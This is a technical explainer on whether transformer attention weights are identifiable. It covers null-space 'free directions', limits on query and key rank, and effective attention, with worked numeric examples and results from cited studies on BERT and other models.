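All three rows of weights lie on one line. Adding t × (1, −2, 1) to the first row subtracts 2t from the middle token's weight and adds t to each of the others. The weights still sum to one because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the output is still 2.1 because 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0. Setting t = −0.2 gives the second row, and t = 0.25 gives the third. Values of t outside this range would make a weight negative.

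The softmax never produces an exact zero, so a head can get close to the two ends of this line but cannot reach them. For example, it produces the weights (0.4495, 0.001, 0.5495) when the middle token's score is about 6.1 below the first token's and 6.3 below the third's.

### The proof

T is the product EW^VH, and the rank of a product is never higher than the rank of any of its factors. E has d_s rows, W^V has d_v columns and H has d_v rows, so

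rank(T) ≤ min(d_s, d_v)

This is only an upper bound, and the rank in a trained model could be lower. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) measured the rank of T in the first head of a one-layer transformer with d_v = 64 that they had trained on IMDB reviews. When they clipped reviews to different lengths, the rank equalled the number of tokens up to 64 and then stayed at 64.

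The left null space of T has dimension d_s − rank(T), so

dim LN(T) ≥ d_s − d_v

where LN stands for the left null space. If every row of a matrix Ã lies in this space, then ÃT = 0 and (A + Ã)T = AT. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, restate the result in terms of the function that takes A to AT. This function is linear, so it gives different outputs for different matrices only if the zero matrix is the only one it sends to zero, and that requires rank(T) = d_s.

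Their version makes it easier to see that a long input is enough to make the weights non-unique, but a short input also does so if one row of T is a combination of the others. Repeated words are the simplest case. Many current language models use rotary position embeddings, which put position information only into the queries and keys. In the first layer of such a model, two occurrences of a word have the same value vector, so weight can move between them without changing the output.

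Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to avoid dependent rows by enlarging the value vectors to 512 entries, which should allow unique weights for inputs of up to 512 tokens. But dependent rows still appeared in inputs longer than about 380 tokens. The researchers attribute this to words in the same text having related meanings, which makes it more likely in a longer text that one vector is a combination of others. In ordinary BERT, Brunner and colleagues found no null space for inputs shorter than 64 tokens.

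So far nothing has kept the changed weights a valid row of attention weights. In the three-token example, (2, −1, 0) is also in the left null space of T. Adding a tenth of it to the first row gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), and the output is still 2.1, but the weights now sum to 1.1. Brunner and colleagues exclude such changes by appending a column of ones to T. A change ã with ã[T, 1] = 0 preserves both the output and the sum. The extra column raises the rank by at most one, so

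dim LN([T, 1]) ≥ d_s − d_v − 1

For the three tokens, the dimension is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the space is the line through the origin and (1, −2, 1). I call any such ã a free direction.

The weights must also stay non-negative, and here the softmax helps. Because all its weights are strictly positive, each of them can fall a little. If the smallest weight in a row is 0.001, any change whose entries are all smaller than that keeps the whole row positive, and we can shrink a free direction until its entries are as small as we like. Every row that a softmax produces therefore has alternatives, as long as a free direction exists. To see how far a row a can move along ã, divide the weight at each negative entry of ã by the size of that entry, and take the smallest result:

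λ_max = min a_i / |ã_i|, over all i with ã_i < 0

For the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the direction (1, −2, 1), the only negative entry is −2, so λ_max = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. In the opposite direction, (−1, 2, −1), the two negative entries give limits of 0.2 and 0.3, so λ_max is the smaller one, 0.2. Moving by λ_max in each direction reaches the two ends of the line.

### How far the weights can move

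The range of alternative weights shrinks when a free direction has to take weight from a position that has almost none. The row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) outputs 1.03. Its alternatives run only from (0.97, 0.03, 0) to (0.985, 0, 0.015), so they all put at least 97% of the weight on the first token. The row (1, 0, 0) has no alternatives.

Brunner and colleagues treat such one-hot rows, with a single weight of one and zeros elsewhere, as the extreme case. Another row can give the same output as a one-hot row only if some free direction has its single negative entry at the position that holds all the weight. For example, (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both output 2. A row close to the first, such as (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), can therefore move nearly all its weight off the middle token without changing the output.

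The two tokens differ in where their value vectors lie. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that the possible outputs of a head, for a given set of value vectors, are exactly the vectors' convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For the values 1, 2 and 3, the hull is the stretch of the number line from 1 to 3. The first and third tokens are at its corners, and the second is inside. Only one set of weights gives an output at a corner, unless several positions share that corner, whereas many sets may give the same output inside the hull. A heat map with one bright cell is therefore more trustworthy if that position's value vector is a corner of the hull, but the heat map does not show whether it is.

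Even in a long input, where most of the weights are tiny, the weights can change a lot without changing the output. Moving them along a free direction until one reaches zero leaves the output the same, and that position can then be dropped. A free direction exists as long as more than d_v + 1 positions remain, so repeating this step puts all the weight on at most d_v + 1 positions. This result is known as Carathéodory's theorem. If a head of dimension 128 spreads its attention over 8,000 tokens, some row with at most 129 non-zero weights gives exactly the same output, and a softmax can come arbitrarily close to that row. With three tokens and d_v = 1, two positions are enough, as in (0, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.45, 0, 0.55).

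### The count in current models

For a head of dimension 128 with 8,000 visible tokens, the proof guarantees at least 8,000 − 128 − 1 = 7,871 free directions. Both the head dimension and the token count are modest by current standards. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with heads of dimension 128, 256 and 512 on sequences of 262,144 tokens.

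Each extra entry in the value vectors removes at most one free direction, so removing them all would take value vectors with about as many entries as the input has tokens. Developers have little reason to build such heads. In the smaller of the two model sizes that Tokui and colleagues trained, widening queries, keys and values from 128 to 512 raised the average score on a set of long-context tests from 31.3 to 41.2. Widening only the queries and keys, which would not reduce the number of free directions, raised it to 37.8. Widening only the values would reduce that number, but it left the score at 31.3. These are averages over three runs that differed by several points, and the number of heads also changed, so the comparison is rough.

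OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that do not quite fit the proof's assumptions. Each head has a learned extra term in the denominator of its softmax, which allows it to give almost no weight to any token. The token weights therefore sum to less than one. Because this sum can vary, the number of free directions is at least d_s − d_v, one more than in an ordinary head. The layers alternate between attending to the whole context and to a window of 128 tokens. The heads have dimension 64, so even the short window leaves at least 64 free directions.

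| Head | d_v | Visible tokens | Free directions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 64 | 128 | 63 |
| BERT-base, longest input | 64 | 512 | 447 |
| gpt-oss, windowed layer | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| gpt-oss, full layer | 64 | 131,072 | 131,008 |
| Narrowest in Tokui and colleagues | 128 | 262,144 | 262,015 |
| Widest in Tokui and colleagues | 512 | 262,144 | 261,631 |

Under a causal mask, the count depends on the row. An alternative to row i must keep the zeros at later positions, which leaves i weights to change and at least i − d_v − 1 free directions. In an ordinary head of dimension 128, the proof guarantees no free directions for the first 129 rows, one for row 130 and 7,871 for row 8,000. The last row has the most, and the model predicts the next token from that row's position.

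These figures treat each head separately, but a layer adds its heads' outputs together, so changes in different heads can also cancel. In gpt-oss, each layer has 64 heads of dimension 64, which together produce 4,096 numbers per position. The output projections map these to a vector of 2,880 numbers. If each head's value vectors span all 64 dimensions, there are at least 1,216 more directions in which the heads' outputs can change without changing the layer's output.

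### The same limit in work on efficiency

Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, reached the same limit while asking whether language models need to attend to their whole context. They prove that if the dimension d of the value vectors is less than N − 1, where N is the number of tokens, there are two different rows of attention weights that give the same output. With a million tokens, a head would need value vectors with about a million entries for every possible row to give a different output.

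The proof starts from uniform weights of 1/N. It scales a free direction so that its largest entry has size one, then adds a small multiple of it to the uniform row to get one alternative and subtracts the same multiple to get another. This constructs only one pair of rows near the uniform one, so the result is narrower than the 2019 result of Brunner and colleagues, who show how to find alternatives to any row that a softmax can produce.

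Joshi and colleagues conclude that dense attention is "inherently lossy" and that models should attend to only a few tokens. The theorem supports the first claim better than the second. The output doesn't preserve the weights that produced it, but a model may have no use for them. A sum of prices doesn't preserve the individual prices either, but it is still the right amount to pay. Carathéodory's theorem is not a better argument for using few tokens, because the positions that reproduce the output exactly need not be the ones with the largest weights, and finding them would require computing the dense output first.

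The better evidence for their position is experimental. They had Qwen3.5-27B repair software from the Django project while attending to only some positions as it generated text. One setting kept about 22% of the positions and another about 4%, mostly those with the largest weights. This changed each layer's attention output by about 1.3% and 8.8%, respectively. On the 58 tasks where every setting produced a repair that could be tested, the model solved 77.6% with dense attention, 79.3% with the 22% setting and 75.9% with the 4% setting.

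The gap was wider on the full set of 114 tasks, with results of 61.4%, 53.1% and 51.8%. Joshi and colleagues blame most of it on server crashes in their sparse attention software. Crashes do not explain all of it, because the model ran out of turns on 11 tasks in each sparse setting and on only 4 with dense attention. The 58-task selection excludes those failures.

### Equal outputs and nearly equal predictions

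The proof concerns outputs that are exactly equal apart from rounding, whereas the Django experiment concerns nearly equal behaviour after a small change in the attention output. The attention weights affect the rest of the network only through AT, so if AT stays the same, so does everything computed from it. Even if the weights in every head of every layer were replaced at once, with each head's AT kept the same, every layer would pass the same input to the next. T would therefore stay the same in every layer, and so would the final prediction.

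Swap experiments, such as Jain and Wallace's, allow much more change in the weights, because only the prediction has to stay nearly the same. The final score in their binary classifiers averages one number per position, as in the three-token example. For an IMDB review of average length, the weights can therefore move in at least 177 directions without changing the prediction at all, although most of these would change the averaged vector.

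Different attention weights can therefore lead to the same prediction without giving the same head output. For an input of 40 tokens, the output of a BERT head may determine its weights uniquely, yet very different weights may still lead to the same classification. Evidence that predictions stay the same when weights are swapped does not confirm the proof. The swap experiments can also count against a heat map for a short input, where the proof guarantees nothing.

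*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that may appear to contradict this. In a standard GPT-type model, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when the initial parameters are random, and ordinary training does not create them. In billions of comparisons across six language models, no two prompts produced the same vector.

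The two results don't contradict each other, because changing the prompt changes the value vectors as well as the weights, while Brunner and colleagues hold the value vectors fixed. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all positions in one layer. Anyone who has the model can then run it on that prompt and read off the weights it used. Brunner and colleagues prove that other weights would have given the same head output. Bhardwaj and colleagues object that this proof doesn't consider whether the head's queries and keys could have produced those other weights.

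## Whether the model could have produced the alternative weights

Bhardwaj and colleagues object that a head cannot average with arbitrary weights. It computes its weights from queries and keys, and there may be no queries and keys of the right size that produce a given alternative. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore call attention weights unidentifiable only if the head could also have computed an alternative, a condition that Brunner and colleagues did not impose.

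### The limit on the scores

The matrix of scores (logits) QKᵀ/√d_k is d_s × d_s, but its rank is at most d_k because Q and K each have only d_k columns. For 128 tokens in a BERT head, the matrix is 128 × 128 and its rank is at most 64. With d_k = 1, each score is one number from the query times one number from the key, so the order of the tokens by score must be the same at every position or exactly reversed.

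To find out whether a head could produce a matrix of weights B, one has to undo the softmax by taking logarithms:

score_ij = log B_ij + c_i

The constant c_i can be any number, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged. For example, the logarithms of the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) are −1.61, −0.69 and −1.20. Adding 1.61 to each gives the scores 0, 0.92 and 0.41, which produce the same weights. A head can produce B only if some choice of constants gives a score matrix of rank d_k or less. The choice of constants can lower the rank by at most one, so weights without special structure need a score matrix of rank at least d_s − 1.

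Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) had already used this step in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*. They proved that a head can produce any positive weights if its dimension is at least the number of tokens and the input vectors are linearly independent. Smaller heads cannot always do so. In their example, two tokens have the one-dimensional input vectors 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever the model has learned, so its weights are always 0.5 and 0.5. Bhojanapalli and colleagues considered this limit a defect and recommended larger heads, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues think it helps anyone who wants unique weights.

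However, the limit does not guarantee unique weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for a head that uses its raw scores as weights, without a softmax. They choose d_k linearly independent rows of the score matrix, so that every other row is a combination of them. They add a vector from the left null space of T to each chosen row, then add combinations of these vectors to the other rows with the same coefficients. The output stays the same and the rank does not exceed d_k. This construction fails with a softmax because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

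### A test on film reviews

For the softmax case, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 64-dimensional keys and values on IMDB reviews, and sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative weight matrices by combining free directions with random coefficients and shrinking the changes until no weight was negative. They then took the logarithms of these weights and chose the row constants that minimized the rank. Every alternative required scores with rank above the allowed 64.

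The head therefore could not have produced any of these alternatives, but it may be able to produce others. Matrices of rank 64 or less are such a thin subset of all 128 × 128 matrices that random sampling practically never finds one, just as a random point in a plane practically never lands on a given line, even though the line has infinitely many points. We should expect all thousand random alternatives to fail whether or not reachable ones exist.

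Some alternative weights are easy to construct. Suppose two positions have the same value vector but different keys. In a head without a causal mask, swapping the two keys swaps the two weights in every row and leaves the head's output unchanged.

The test was also stricter than the classifier's prediction requires. The classifier has one layer and predicts from the final vector at the first position, so only the first row of attention weights affects the prediction. A single row of scores has rank at most one, so if the keys may change, the model can produce any positive alternative to that row, even with d_k = 1. A query of 1 and keys equal to the logarithms of the desired weights will produce it, with no scaling needed because √1 = 1.

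An exact rank test also excludes alternatives that a head could closely approximate. If the keys lie at different points on a circle, a long enough query pointing at one of them gives it nearly all the weight, so two dimensions are enough for rows that are close to one-hot. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) proves more generally that the head dimension needed to approximate any attention matrix with few non-zero weights per row and column grows only with the logarithm of the input length, with or without a causal mask. But the constants are large, so the theorem does not show that a typical 64-dimensional head could approximate such matrices. If the target matrix has 128 tokens and one non-zero weight per row, and the approximation must keep every other weight below a tenth of that one, the formula gives about 3,400 dimensions.

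### Counting the reachable alternatives

Counting unknowns and equations gives a rough idea of how many alternative weights the model could produce. The count depends on whether the keys can change. A language model generating text has already stored the keys of earlier tokens, so the first case is a change to one query alone. A query has d_k numbers, and keeping the output the same imposes d_v equations, however long the input is. When the two dimensions are equal, solutions are typically isolated points. For 8,000 tokens and dimensions of 128, the original proof guarantees 7,871 directions in which the weights can change without changing the output, but a small change to the query would typically not move the weights along any of them.

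If the three tokens with values 1, 2 and 3 have keys of 0, 0.92 and 0.41, a query of 1 gives the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the output 2.1. The only other query that gives the same output is about 3.7, and its weights are (0.03, 0.84, 0.13). The middle token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.84, so an isolated alternative can still produce a very different heat map.

When the keys are larger than the values, there are more unknowns than equations. Tokui and colleagues widened only the queries and keys to 512 in some models, which gives 512 free numbers and 128 equations per query and suggests a continuous family of alternative weights. When the keys are smaller than the values, there are more equations than unknowns, and the original weights are typically the only solution.

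If all the keys and queries can change in a head without a mask, the only limit on the score matrix is its rank. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) show in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that an n × n matrix of rank r has r(2n − r) free numbers. For 128 tokens and a rank of 64, that is 64 × 192 = 12,288. Adding the same vector to every key adds a constant to each row of scores, so 64 of these numbers don't affect the weights. Keeping all 128 outputs unchanged imposes 128 × 64 = 8,192 equations, which leaves about 4,000 free numbers. Without the rank limit, each of the 128 rows would have 63 free directions, for a total of 8,064. By this count, the limit removes half of the freedom to change the weights.

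These counts are not a proof, since the equations need not be independent. One could check their independence for a particular head, though Bhardwaj and colleagues did not. When a query changes slightly, the change in output depends on the attention-weighted covariance between keys and value vectors. If this covariance matrix is invertible for every row, a suitable change to the queries can compensate for any small change to the keys. In the three-token example, moving the third key from 0.41 to 0.46 and the query from 1 to 0.82 changes the weights to (0.22, 0.46, 0.32) but keeps the output at 2.1.

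They postulated that smaller keys make the weights more identifiable, and counting unknowns and equations gives this some support. In a long input, the scores have about 2d_k unknowns per token, against d_v equations. When d_k is below about half of d_v, the equations outnumber the unknowns even if all the keys can change. For 128 tokens and values of 64 numbers, this happens once d_k falls to 37.

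### One text or every text

A trained model computes the keys for every text with the same learned matrices, so it cannot set them independently for each text. Henry and colleagues proved that, for a single softmax attention layer, the outputs for all possible inputs generically (outside a negligible set of exceptions) determine the value matrix and the product of the query and key matrices. They conjectured a similar result for deeper networks, which Konda (2026) proved for softmax in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*. Konda's networks have one unmasked head per layer and no feed-forward layers or residual connections. In such a network, the full input-output function generically determines the attention weights in every layer for every text, even though a single output may be compatible with many sets of weights.

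Even in these simple networks, detecting a difference in the weights may be hard. Konda's proof uses inputs whose tokens are nearly identical, and each layer shrinks the differences between them from size ε to about ε³. Someone who measured only derivatives at the zero input would need 3rd-order derivatives to detect the last layer's scores in a one-layer network, and 55th-order derivatives in a four-layer one.

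Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finite Probes Suffice* that a finite number of inputs can be enough to determine the function computed by a stack of multi-head attention layers, again without feed-forward layers or normalisation. If one can observe the output of every layer, 19,201 suitably chosen inputs are enough for almost any stack with BERT-base's 768-dimensional vectors and 12 heads.

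### Smaller keys and wider values

Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed two changes to the architecture. One is to make the keys smaller. The other is to give each head value vectors as wide as the token vectors, here 512 numbers, and to add the heads' results instead of placing them side by side. They trained one-layer models with eight heads on ten text classification datasets and reported these accuracies, in per cent:

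| Dataset | Usual values, d_k = 64 | Usual values, d_k = 1 | Wide values, d_k = 64 | Wide values, d_k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 80.3 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| TREC | 78.6 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 84.1 |
| SST | 57.4 | 64.3 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
| SNLI | 65.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Yelp | 85.7 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia | 95.7 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 97.9 |
| Sogou News | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| AG News | 87.0 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
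| Yahoo Answers | 61.6 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| Amazon | 88.7 | 92.4 | 90.7 | 92.5 |

With the usual values, shrinking the keys from 64 numbers to one raised accuracy on every dataset, by 1.6 to 8.1 points. Making the weights more identifiable therefore need not reduce accuracy on tasks like these. But a head with one-number keys can rank the tokens in only one order or its reverse, so if this restriction doesn't reduce accuracy on a task, the task needs little from attention. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that harder tasks need larger keys.

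In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The models failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the examples.

Small keys seem to harm language modelling less. For *Thin Keys, Full Values*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 6 billion parameters whose heads had keys of 32 numbers and values of 128. After 20 billion tokens its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9.2, against 9.3 for a 7-billion-parameter model with full-sized keys. These keys are well below half the size of the values, so by the count above, alternative weights should be rare even if all the keys can change.

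Shrinking the keys of an already trained model reduced accuracy more. After Yao and colleagues cut Mistral-7B's keys to a quarter of their size and fine-tuned the model on general text, it solved 25.8% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 29.9% for the same model with full keys and the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's own training problems narrowed the gap, with scores of 51.2% for the smaller keys and 53.7% for the full keys.

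Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Sigma* that halving the key dimension changed the average benchmark score of models with about a billion parameters by less than 0.3 points. But a trained layer expanded the keys again before the model computed attention scores, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of smaller keys.

Wide values also raised accuracy on all ten datasets at d_k = 64, perhaps because the model had more parameters. At d_k = 1, they changed accuracy by less than a point, except on SST, where it fell by 4.4 points.

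Wide value vectors kept the weights unique on IMDB for texts of up to about 380 tokens, but this limit depends on a numerical threshold. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted a direction of change in the weights as affecting the output if its effect was more than about 1/16,000 of the strongest direction's. Weights that count as unique may therefore have very different alternatives that produce almost the same output.

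### Whether identifiable weights explain better

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured rank and accuracy and left the effect on explanation to future work. They did not test whether the heat maps of their more identifiable models better predict how deleting a word changes the output.

Naim and Asher connect the two ideas more directly. They regard a faithful explanation as one that supports statements of the form "had the weights been different, the prediction would have been different", and argue that unidentifiable weights cannot support such statements. They project the weights of existing models, rather than changing the architecture, and check whether replacing one projected set with another changes the prediction. This shows whether the prediction depends on the projected weights, but not whether the words with large weights mattered to it. One could test that by training the usual and the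 more identifiable designs on the same texts and deleting words in order of weight, as Serrano and Smith deleted hidden states and sentences. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

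## Effective attention: removing the part of the weights that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues left the architecture as it was and changed what a researcher looks at. Their effective attention is what remains of the weights without the part in the left null space of T:

effective attention = A − projection of A onto LN(T)

The subtracted part is called null attention. Brunner and colleagues proposed using effective attention alongside the raw weights as a diagnostic tool, hoping to uncover interactions that null attention hides.

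Effective weights can be negative, and their rows don't have to sum to one. Brunner and colleagues considered keeping each sum at one but decided against it, because T alone determines which changes to the weights affect the output. They also thought the signs of effective weights might be informative. Naim and Asher disagreed and later proposed a variant that keeps each sum at one.

### How to compute it

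Brunner and colleagues described the calculation in one sentence, and Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, wrote it out. It uses the singular value decomposition,

T = UΣRᵀ

The columns of U have length one and are at right angles to one another, and so are those of R. Σ is zero except for non-negative numbers on its diagonal, called singular values. If a row of weights equals a column of U, the length of the head's output is that column's singular value. Columns with a singular value of zero produce no output, and together they span the left null space. The procedure has four steps:

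1. Compute the full decomposition, in which U has d_s columns.
2. Choose a threshold and treat every singular value below it as zero. The number of singular values left is the numerical rank, r.
3. For each row a of A, take the dot product with each of the d_s − r columns of U that have no remaining singular value. Multiply each column by its dot product and add up the results to get the null attention.
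4. Subtract the null attention from a.

Finding the null space requires a full singular value decomposition. Sun and Marasović decompose the value matrix V instead of T, which gives the same null space as long as the rows of H are linearly independent. For 128 tokens, V is 128 × 64 and has only 64 singular values, usually all non-zero. The null space then comes from the other 64 columns of U, which have no singular values and which a reduced decomposition omits. Sun and Marasović's formula counts the singular values that equal zero, so applying it literally to V would usually give no null space. Computing aU_rU_rᵀ, where U_r contains only the r columns of U with non-zero singular values, gives the same result and needs only a reduced decomposition.

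The threshold for treating singular values as zero is necessary because rounding turns exact zeros into tiny numbers, but the choice of threshold can greatly change the effective attention. Suppose three tokens have the transformed value vectors (1, 0), (2, 0.001) and (3, 0), and the weights are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The smaller singular value is about 1/4,400 of the larger. If the threshold keeps it, the effective attention is (0.11, 0.50, 0.33), and the middle token has the largest weight. Discarding it changes the effective attention to about (0.15, 0.30, 0.45), which gives the third token the largest weight. The head outputs for these two sets of weights differ by only about 0.0002.

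Trained models may well have such weak directions. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that in the final layer of a pretrained language model, most heads' value vectors have 90% of their variance in fewer than half of the d_v directions. A threshold that kept only 90% of the variance would therefore create a null space even for many inputs shorter than d_v. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), which examines the features that weight matrices in language models respond to, calls the exact null space "brittle for learned matrices" and uses a threshold of this kind instead. Such a threshold is reasonable for finding directions with little effect, but the weights it removes still affect the output.

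### The shortest row with the same output

A second formula makes it easier to see what effective attention measures. The pseudoinverse of T, written T⁺, is a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square or has dependent rows. It inverts the non-zero singular values and leaves the zeros alone. For a row of weights a with head output o = aT,

effective attention = aTT⁺ = oT⁺

Any other row with the same output equals the effective attention plus some nonzero row n from the left null space. Because n is orthogonal to the effective attention, adding it always makes the row longer. Effective attention is therefore the shortest row of numbers that produces the head's output.

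Effective attention also depends only on the output o and the transformed value vectors T, so someone could compute it without seeing the attention weights, the queries or the keys. It is unique by construction because a rule selects it from the candidate weights, but that rule uses no information about which candidate the head computed.

Every effective weight lies between −1 and 1, because a row of attention weights has length at most one and a projection cannot lengthen it. Sun and Marasović's remark that some may be larger than 1 is mistaken.

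### What a token supplied

In the earlier example, three tokens have transformed values 1, 2 and 3, weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and an output of 2.1. T has a single column, so its pseudoinverse is that column transposed and divided by the sum of its squared entries, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Each effective weight is the token's value times 2.1/14 = 0.15, which gives (0.15, 0.30, 0.45). These weights sum to 0.9 and produce the same output, 0.15 + 0.60 + 1.35 = 2.1. The null attention is (0.05, 0.20, −0.15).

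The raw weights rank the middle token first, and the effective weights rank the third token first. Here the raw weights are the better guide to what happened. The head multiplied each value by its weight and added 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9, so the middle token supplied the most. Other raw weights on the same values show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Raw weights | Output | Amounts supplied | Effective attention |
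|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 2.1 | 0.2, 1.0, 0.9 | (0.15, 0.30, 0.45) |
| (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 2.1 | 0, 1.8, 0.3 | (0.15, 0.30, 0.45) |
| (0.45, 0, 0.55) | 2.1 | 0.45, 0, 1.65 | (0.15, 0.30, 0.45) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | (0.07, 0.14, 0.21) |

With the third set of weights, the middle token contributes nothing to the output but still has an effective weight of 0.30. In the last row, the head's output comes entirely from the first token, and no other valid attention weights give that output. Yet the first token has the smallest effective weight. The effective weights are the shortest row that gives this output, and that row is shorter than (1, 0, 0) only because it need not sum to one.

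With longer value vectors the ranking is less rigid, but the same principle holds. For a given output, the effective weight of position j is the dot product of its transformed value vector t_j with one fixed vector:

effective weight of j = t_j · c, where c = (TᵀT)⁺oᵀ

The effective weights depend on the raw weights only through o. Two positions with the same value vector therefore always get the same effective weight, even if their raw weights are 0.6 and 0. In that case, each gets 0.3 if the other value vectors are linearly independent of theirs. A position whose value vector is zero gets an effective weight of zero. Effective weights can also be negative. If the third token's value were −1 instead of 3, the output would be 0.9 and the effective attention would be (0.15, 0.30, −0.15), although that token's raw weight is 0.3.

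Effective attention is therefore the row of weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that reproduces the output from the available value vectors, not a measure of how much each token supplied. This row tends to spread weight over many positions. If a head puts all its weight on one position, the effective weight that remains there, averaged over the choice of position, is the rank of T divided by the number of tokens. For a BERT head and 128 tokens, that is at most 64/128, or one half.

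### Causal models

Positions hidden by a causal mask get no weight but still have value vectors, so projecting with all the rows of T would move weight onto tokens the head could not use. Suppose the values are again 1, 2 and 3, and the second position has the weights (0.4, 0.6, 0), so its output is 1.6. Using all three values gives the effective attention (0.11, 0.23, 0.34), whose largest entry is on the hidden third token. Using only the two visible values gives (0.32, 0.64), which also produces 1.6.

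Cunningham and Cirone write a causal head's output at position i as a sum over positions 1 to i. Effective attention for row i of the attention matrix must likewise use only the first i rows of T, so each row needs its own projection. When i is at most d_v, those rows of T are usually linearly independent, so there is no null space to remove and effective attention equals raw attention.

A separate decomposition for each of thousands of rows would be slow. This can be avoided because the formula for c also works with value vectors in place of transformed ones, and VᵀV is only d_v × d_v. Each new token adds one term to VᵀV, so for 8,000 tokens and a head dimension of 128, one would update a 128 × 128 matrix at each step and never build one with 8,000 columns. However, forming VᵀV squares the singular values of V, which makes the weakest directions less accurate.

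### Brunner and colleagues' findings on BERT

Brunner and colleagues applied effective attention to BERT-base, using Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia samples, which have at most 128 tokens. They computed the Pearson correlation between raw and effective attention for each text. The correlation was exactly 1 below 64 tokens, where there was nothing to remove, and fell as texts grew beyond that length. Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the comparison and also found raw and effective attention identical for short inputs.

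They then averaged each head's attention to certain kinds of token. Clark and colleagues had found that raw attention favours CLS in early layers, SEP in middle layers, and periods and commas in deep layers. The averages for effective attention showed neither the SEP peak nor the sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Periods and commas generally had more effective attention than CLS or SEP.

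A small effective weight does not by itself show that a token is irrelevant to a head's output. In the three-token example with weights (1, 0, 0), the peak on the first token nearly disappears, though the whole output comes from that token. Effective attention alone therefore does not support Brunner and colleagues' conclusion that the SEP peak lies in the null space and is irrelevant to the output of the middle layers. If a head changes only its weight on SEP, its output changes by that amount times SEP's transformed value vector, which is zero only if the vector is zero. The conclusion is still roughly right for SEP, but for other reasons. Clark and colleagues' gradients also suggested that attention to SEP has little effect, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that SEP's transformed value vectors are short. A short value vector also tends to get a small effective weight, which probably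 explains why the peak vanished.

Their most detailed analysis of a single head used a passage about "military brats", the children of soldiers. A head in layer 4 put most of its raw attention on CLS, SEP and positions near the current word. The effective attention was more even. It was still strongest near the current word but had practically nothing on CLS or SEP, because the raw weight on those tokens was all in the null attention. Away from the diagonal, the largest effective weight linked "make", in "the mobility of teenagers might make them less likely to attract attention", to another "them" 48 positions away, in the passage's first sentence. Both uses of "them" refer to the same young people.

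Brunner and colleagues presented this as a case where effective attention uncovers a relation that the raw weights obscure, and warned against extrapolating from a single observation. But the link to the distant "them" could also appear even if that word contributed almost nothing to the head's output. The second "them" comes directly after "make", a position this head tends to attend to. Two occurrences of the same word are likely to have similar value vectors in an early layer, and the projection gives similar effective weights to positions with similar value vectors. Comparing the two value vectors and the raw weights on them would show which explanation is right for this example.

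### Five classification tasks

Sun and Marasović set out to test these observations on more than one text. They fine-tuned BERT-base, with ordinary attention, on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests:

- RTE, on whether one text implies another
- MRPC, on whether two sentences are paraphrases
- QNLI, on whether a sentence contains the answer to a question
- SST-2, on whether a sentence from a film review is positive
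- STS-B, on how similar two sentences are in meaning

At test time they replaced each head's attention with its effective attention, which should leave the predictions unchanged.

Sun and Marasović's main comparison used a classifier from *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), in which Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five kinds. In vertical maps, most positions attend to the same few tokens, mainly CLS and SEP. In diagonal maps, positions attend to the previous or next token. A third kind combines both patterns. In block maps, positions attend to tokens within the same one of two sentences. All other maps are classed as heterogeneous. Sun and Marasović applied the classifier to 1,000 randomly chosen maps. The table gives the percentage in each class, first for raw and then for effective attention. The average text lengths come from *ADePT*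 (2025), a study of fine-tuning that used the same datasets.

| Task | Average length | Vertical | Vertical + diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 54.4 | 27.9 → 11.5 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
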